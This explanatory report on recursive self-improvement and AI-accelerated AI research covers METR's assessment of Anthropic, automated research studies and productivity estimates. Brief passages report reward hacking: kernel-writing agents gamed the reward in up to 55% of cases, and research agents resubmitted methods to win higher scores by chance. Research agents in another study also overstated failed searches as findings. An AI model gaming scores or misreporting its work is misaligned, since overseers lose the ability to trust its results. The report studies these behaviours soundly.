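Hidden tests help against reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to write faster kernels, then checked whether the gains persisted in real training runs. By their measure, the original agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%. The drop is encouraging because the system hadn't selected for it.

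A model can also deteriorate if its developers train it on its own output. Suppose one in every 1,000 texts it writes concerns a certain rare disease. If it writes 1,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. The successor may then be unable to write about the disease, so the texts it produces to train the next model would omit it too. Researchers call this gradual loss of variety "model collapse".

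Developers can reduce errors by filtering what the model learns from. STaR, a 2022 method, trains a model only on reasoning that led to a correct answer. But a filter can't restore topics the model has stopped writing about. The training method matters too. When Jiang and colleagues used a common alternative method on their corrections, the model learned to hand customers to a human agent immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases.

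Even when self-improvement works, checking the changes can take more computation than the changes save. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compared three elaborate self-improvement methods with an agent that kept one short page of notes about its failures. The comparison used two models and two series of programming tasks. The agent with notes was at least as accurate as all three methods in every setting, and on average used 66% to 71% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the tokens that the three methods used for improvement.

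One of these methods, Meta-Harness, used 184 million tokens on 89 tasks, while the agent with notes used 214 million. But Meta-Harness used another 578 million to improve itself. If it stopped improving and kept saving tokens at the same rate, it would need about 1,700 tasks to save that many. A large company might have that many tasks in a day, so the method could still be worthwhile there. The experiment mainly shows that, over a short series of tasks, the improvement process uses more tokens than it saves.

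Self-improving systems may be able to check new versions with less testing. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes ELITE, a system from November 2026 that compares the code of several new versions and combines their useful parts without scoring each version on tasks. It reportedly raised an agent's score on a harder version of SWE-bench from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took almost nine times as long. ELITE still needed ordinary tests at the end to show that the combined agent was better.

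### How often do researchers test for recursion?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 self-improvement studies from before mid-October 2026, of which 90 described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Among those 90 studies, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used to choose changes, and 22% evaluated at least two complete reruns. These figures are probably too high, because an AI assistant did most of the initial classification. In a random sample that people checked, the figures were 45% and 14%.

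Twenty-six studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better. Most included some relevant comparison, and the results usually favoured the new procedure, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with equal budgets. Recursion therefore remains unproven partly because so few studies ran this test, and the lack of proof is weaker evidence against recursion than 26 failed tests would be.

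Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in a September survey, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. They did not find that existing studies establish self-improvement that is unrestricted or reliably accelerates. They named poor feedback, interactions between changes and a lack of independent testing as the main obstacles. The survey has not been peer reviewed.

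Recursive improvement can be quite ordinary. *From Grind to Grasp* gives the example of a search procedure that organises data as it works, which makes further improvement easier for several rounds. Similarly, someone who files papers while looking for a document makes each search quicker than the last, until all the papers are in order.

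## Can AI do the research that building better AI requires?

In most of these self-improvement experiments, people chose the goal and the test, and the AI system only had to raise the score. A researcher at an AI company has to do more. Suppose she notices that a model contradicts itself in long conversations. She first decides whether the problem is worth a month of her time. Then she designs an experiment to compare two ways of training the model, writes the code and runs it. Finally, she judges the result and decides what to try next.

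By late 2026, AI systems could do much of the work of coding and running experiments for researchers, often faster than the researchers could. There is much less evidence that they can choose the research question, judge the results or decide what to try next.

### Writing code and running experiments

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calculates this as the share of lines in its production software that it can trace to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and programs generate some of the remaining lines automatically. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a newer figure from the company's stock-market filing, more than 90% of code contributions in September.

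Claude can write 90% of the code without doing 90% of the engineering. If an engineer spends a morning working out what a program should do and Claude then writes all 500 lines in a minute, Claude has written 100% of the code. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, because a model can write 300 lines where a careful programmer would write 30. According to the filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in July to September 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic had already said that an earlier figure of eight times almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

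Running experiments involves many small repairs, and agents are good at those too. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, a job that normally takes two to three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change at that company. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In August, each researcher who ran experiments ran more of them than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had more computing power.

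### Reaching a goal that people have set

Anthropic asks each new model to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The models can still be compared fairly because they all started with the same program. But this is about as narrow as research tasks get, because a computer can measure success by whether the program passes fixed checks and how long it takes to run.

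Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The study covered ten ways models misbehave, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistake or helping with a disguised harmful request. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could build on one another's shared results and code.

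A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined scores from three to five benchmarks with the geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems.

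Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much fast trial and error can achieve. A second test is better evidence about the quality of the agents' ideas. Agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

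Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which they excluded. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

One part of the study came close to recursion. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. So a model can do a useful part of training a stronger one. But people chose the problems and the audit, and Sonnet could only create data, not invent training methods. The aim was also to make Opus better behaved rather than more capable.

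In an earlier Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, though their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic calls the project open-ended because the agents designed every experiment themselves, but they could see from the score whether each experiment had brought them closer to the goal.

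Many research questions have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on these questions could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Two research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on questions of this kind. The agents worked on the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or recall them from training. Researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

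One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a shift in the data given to a model for analysing tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, separate credit for AI chips, its own computer and web access. It could also start subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. People intervened three times, to repair a bug in the harness, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. They didn't suggest how to answer the questions.

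The authors rejected both papers:

| Grade | Personas | Shifts in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They fixed faults in their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced literature reviews that impressed the authors. Of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

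The agents went wrong when interpreting their results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using tests too weak to rule them out. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, though six failed approaches would not be enough to show that.

Criticism didn't help the agents much. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. The agents needed to start again with a better experiment, but they responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. They also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the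 nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use AI reviewers to train better researchers, since the reviewers seemed to recognise bad work. This experiment can't show whether that would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

To check whether the model or harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better in that it found a real data set with the right kind of shift. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly. It made no new contribution either.

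Two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, they would still fail on both questions 49% of the time. But the grades were well below the standard for acceptance and the same faults appeared in every run, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The graders may also have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They disclose this as a possible bias and published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged them to present a failed search as a discovery.

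Opus 4.8 wasn't Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do AI research. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have come out since, and they are much better at other long tasks. The failures are therefore good evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but weaker evidence about those of November.

### Passing peer review

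AI systems have also written papers that human reviewers judged good enough to accept. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI, comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Three of its papers went to reviewers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues also mention Zochi, a system from the company Intology, which produced a paper for the main programme of a language research conference in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

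These tasks were much broader than speeding up a program, since nobody gave the systems a number to improve. But workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and peer review is unreliable. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and they reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. If a mediocre paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, at least one of three such papers will get in 58% of the time. One acceptance out of three shows that an AI system can produce a paper that passes review, but not that it can do so reliably.

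### Deciding what to try next

Anthropic tested whether Claude could make better decisions than its researchers in the middle of a project. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, gave various models only the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better in 51% of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, as better in 64%.

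Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had judged badly, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher 42% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same moments. But it concerns single steps in projects people had already chosen, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to notice over several days that a whole approach was failing.

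Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude. The crashing training jobs were an open-ended problem of this kind. Nobody knew the cause, but it was easy to tell when the crashes had stopped. It's much harder to tell when somebody has adequately explained how a language model adopts a persona.

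### How the companies measure automation

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale to rate AI's part in each piece of research and engineering. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any person. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

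Claude can "lead" a task that somebody else chose, whereas a person who leads research usually decides what to study. The index could also rise quickly after a modest improvement in the model. In August more than 64% of the work was still at AL3, and if much of it is close to AL4, a slightly better model could move it there all at once.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much AI contributed to its work. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) explains that one Claude agent picked out about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents, another investigated how the work had been done, and a third rated AI's contribution. At the end of October, Vlădescu still gave the August figure of 26%. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that having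 AI judge AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours had involved at least one human intervention. This shows that the agents usually couldn't work alone for the equivalent of a full day. The figure doesn't measure how much help they needed, because even one brief correction counts as an intervention.

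OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a very small share. Measuring planning by the amount of text understates it, since one page of plans can lead to thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI separately says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

An October study by Anthropic suggests that these human decisions now hold the agents back. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Some of this waiting may matter little, because the person may be busy with another agent. Reading everything that Claude produced in these sessions could also take more than half of the working week in some teams, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с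 27% до 9%* (2026). Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. This is consistent with Claude taking over the well-defined tasks that beginners usually do, though the company was also growing and reorganising at the time.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes measures that don't depend on rating tasks, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If AI replaced researchers, a company would probably spend more of its budget on computing and less on salaries. In April 2026, the value of Claude's work inside Anthropic, at customer prices, exceeded the company's monthly staff costs for the first time, not counting pay in shares. This shows how heavily Anthropic relies on Claude, but the figure includes sales and other non-research work, and using more AI doesn't always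 mean getting more done.

### Who sets the research agenda?

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence in October for the research organisation RAND. It found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. METR's November assessment of Anthropic also found that people controlled the research. A company could have an undisclosed system that is more independent. Sarma and colleagues note that no AI company systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

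Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is probably the closest to a counterexample to RAND's finding. OpenAI made a similar claim in July, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Neither case contradicts the finding, because helping to train a model is only part of designing one.

Anthropic argues that AI could drive rapid progress even if people kept choosing the direction. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Anthropic adds that AI systems may also acquire research judgement, just as they became good at explaining why a joke is funny after failing at first. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much AI development depends on the open-ended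 research they tested.

Judgement matters less when experiments need little time and computing. The agents that worked on misbehaving models could try about 150 methods per problem because each method took only half an hour on one chip, or about 75 hours of computing per problem. Trying that many would be infeasible if each needed a month on thousands of chips. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this difficulty with faults that appear only when a model works for days at a time. They suggest training an AI system to predict whether a method will work before anyone tests it.

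## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI can make a company's research faster even if people keep choosing the research questions. When Claude repairs crashed training jobs in two hours instead of two days, the next experiment starts sooner. One such saving doesn't show that the whole company is moving faster. The best evidence on company-wide speed comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

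### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, the company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models; figures on computing power, algorithms and staffing; internal surveys; records of code output and spending on AI agents; and about 15 interviews. It turned down a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

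METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

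The 95% confidence interval is this wide, from 1.5 to 2.8, because METR had to estimate the two rates from a limited number of models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because benchmark scores may not reflect what the models can do. METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

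The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. thezvi notes that someone could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make this much harder to believe, but they cover only a few months, a short time for measuring a trend.

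### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

Developers usually get better models by training them with more computing power, but steady growth in computing power would add roughly the same number of points every year. It could explain the acceleration in scores only if computing power also began to grow faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration.

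The remaining possible causes of the acceleration are better data, better algorithms, more staff and help from AI. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. METR found that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the estimate. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards.

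The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. In the example above, the index gains 9 extra points a year, and AI would account for about 7 of them. Without AI, the index would rise by about 12 points a year instead of 19, so progress would be about 1.6 times as fast with AI.

AI mostly helps by assisting researchers. ETV Bharat reports that METR understands AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

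### Reasons for doubt

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. Developers can train models on such tasks with automatic checks, so the index may rise faster than the models' ability to do vaguer work. A company could double its rate of progress on coding tests without getting any faster at producing models with better judgement.

Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. Suppose the company would normally gain 13 points a year but gained only 10 in the earlier period because it was still building up its research. A later rise to 19 points a year would look like a 1.9-fold acceleration, but would be less than 1.5 times the normal rate.

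METR also lists possible errors in the other direction. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice. METR saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would hold Anthropic back within a year, but it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident that it found them all.

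The redactions make these doubts harder to resolve. METR could say how much access it had and whether a finding depended on redacted evidence, but it couldn't show that evidence to anyone else. thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If Anthropic is right that the details would help other developers go faster, full publication could worsen the problem METR was investigating. That is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but Anthropic could still show it to a second group of independent experts.

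Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, so the timing is a reason for suspicion. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, says the company began the process with METR earlier in the year and that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. According to thezvi, METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

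These replies address doubts about METR's honesty better than doubts about the choice of company. Anthropic invited METR when it expected progress to accelerate. A company whose progress had stalled would have had less reason to invite anyone, so the result at Anthropic may not be typical of the industry.

Other critics found it contradictory for Anthropic to speed up while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's conduct, but it doesn't affect the measurement.

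A later assessment may be easier to trust. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. This arrangement is separate from the November assessment.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

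Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic considers the threshold met if two things are true:

1. The company observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
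2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that R&D, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up its research changed a lot during 2026. In April, when describing Claude Mythos Preview, it said it was "well short of" a sustained doubling in speed caused by AI. In August, it said AI made its research significantly faster but had probably not doubled its speed. It was less confident than before because its models were getting nearly everything right on its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026). In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but found no sustained doubling.

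In early November Anthropic wrote in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that the threshold had been met, on the basis of models it expected to have in future. Yet the company said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold.

These statements can all be true. The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic can declare the threshold met before any existing model meets it. A model card more narrowly assesses how that one model affects the pace of research.

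METR's figure of about twice the earlier rate is also compatible with the finding in the Opus 5.5 card. METR included newer models and attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. It also compared current progress with the average between March 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. For example, if Anthropic had once sustained 12 points a year but averaged 10, a current rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest rate.

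Not all of the disagreement comes from definitions, however. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold when METR's report came out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. It also concluded that the public report of August understated the acceleration. Outsiders did not learn this until November, which is a weakness in a threshold meant to give early warning.

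Amodei wrote in an essay on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor. In September he had described recursive self-improvement as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". The two statements are consistent, because that ability can grow before any model can do the whole job. But by Anthropic's stricter definition, which requires a fully autonomous system, the November statement means that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived.

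### Why people misjudge their own speed

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, people who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

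METR has good reason to be cautious because of one of its own trials. In early 2025, it randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial doesn't show that AI slows developers down now. In February 2026 METR reported some evidence of a speed-up in a later experiment, but the data had become much less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't accurately measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once. Many developers also no longer wanted to work without AI, which suggests that they found it useful but made it harder to compare work done with and without it.

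Even an accurate estimate of speed can exaggerate the value of AI. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one day that would have taken her 12 days by hand. If the chart is worth only two days of her time, she would not have built it without AI, and she gains only one day. If she spent most of her time on such charts, she could truthfully report a large speed-up and still get only twice as much value from her work.

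When METR surveyed technical workers in May 2026, it therefore asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. These are still self-reports, but they are much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than the Slack polls are.

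The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March was the median of 130 answers about Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that the company thought the true number was somewhat lower. METR criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a good test of whether someone really believes that figure. Suppose Anthropic could give up all AI assistance, and in return its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. If AI really made them four times as productive, the company wouldn't care which it had. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, thinks it very unlikely that AI is worth that much to Anthropic. In *My picture of the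 present in AI*, written before the company announced Mythos Preview, he estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain without asking people how productive they felt. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), he started with Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He then asked how much this increased each researcher's useful output, which he calls researcher uplift.

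His simplest model is:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

The exponent β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa assumes that this share is 50% and that AI doesn't help with their other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This model makes a particular assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa varied the assumption and got almost the same answer:

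| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will spend less time on it once it takes less effort to write. AI must then have made each hour of coding far more productive for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they will spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same amount. The two effects nearly cancel out.

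The calculation also rules out the possibility that code can't replace any other work. If it couldn't, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their output, and would have no reason to produce eight times as much code.

Kwa then allowed for the possibility that AI helps less with the most important code, which lowered his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. A more serious problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, near the middle of that range, eight times the code represents only 4.4 times as much work, and the uplift falls to around 2.

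People may also write code that hardly matters. Kwa gives the example of colleagues who rebuilt a project's entire statistical method for a single check. One reader of Kwa's post reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If research at Anthropic works like that, much of the extra code may go into checking bad ideas faster. The model assumes that researchers divide their time to make the most progress, which is doubtful if they enjoy having AI write programs.

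Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, and he thinks it is probably above 2. Other people at METR disagree with his assumptions. The estimate could also be too low, because AI helps with more than code. If AI made the non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.8 figure would rise to 3.2.

A more productive researcher still needs computing power for experiments, so the company speeds up less than the researcher. Kwa uses a rough rule from Greenblatt, in which the speed of R&D is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.5 makes R&D about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5. This is why Anthropic could truthfully say in April that its R&D had not doubled in speed while its researchers were more than twice as productive. The 1.7 is close to the 1.6 implied by METR's figures for AI's contribution,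 but the two numbers describe different months and both depend on guesses, so their agreement adds only a little confidence.

Kwa's result barely depends on how easily code replaces other work, but only because the increase in code happened to be about eightfold. Putting Anthropic's later figure of 45 times into the same equations gives uplifts of 3.7, 6.7 and 12.2 for the three rows of the table. The later figure is therefore a much weaker guide to how productive the researchers are.

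### Evidence from outside

If AI were greatly speeding up research, some of the results should be visible outside Anthropic. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's models had shown little improvement on the company's real research tasks. This is good evidence against the idea that each new model was much better than the last at AI research on its own.

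It is weaker evidence against METR's finding. METR concluded that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and a model can save its users a lot of time without completing more research tasks on its own. Naam was also writing about a different company, two months before METR published its data on Anthropic's unreleased models.

Counting discoveries is another way to look for acceleration. METR's *Notes* describe an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased their rate. Such records have an advantage over benchmarks and surveys because a discovery is a finished result that somebody wanted. If AI had reportedly doubled the pace of research in a field for several years, but the rate of discovery had not changed, the reported doubling would probably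 mean very little.

A doubling in the rate of discovery is easier to detect when discoveries are common. If a field averages 10 a month, a month with 20 or more would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If it averages one a year, about a quarter of all years would have two or more by chance. The most important discoveries are usually rare, so a real acceleration could go unnoticed for a long time.

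Public records also leave out most of what METR was studying, because Anthropic doesn't announce every improvement to its training methods. A lack of acceleration in public discoveries would therefore be weaker evidence against acceleration inside one company than against acceleration in science generally. The August study also came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although one proof, even an important one, barely changes the rate of discovery.

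Some apparent evidence of acceleration has a simpler explanation. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. METR avoided this problem by studying one company.

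### A one-time speed-up or a recursive one?

Suppose METR is right about the past year. AI's help might have given Anthropic's progress a single push, raised its speed permanently, or started a process in which progress keeps getting faster. If the index rose by 10 points a year before, all three could produce a gain of 19 points in the first year:

| What happened | First year | Second year | Third year |
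|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump of 9 points | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| A lasting increase in speed | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Each year 1.9 times as fast as the last | 19 | 36 | 69 |

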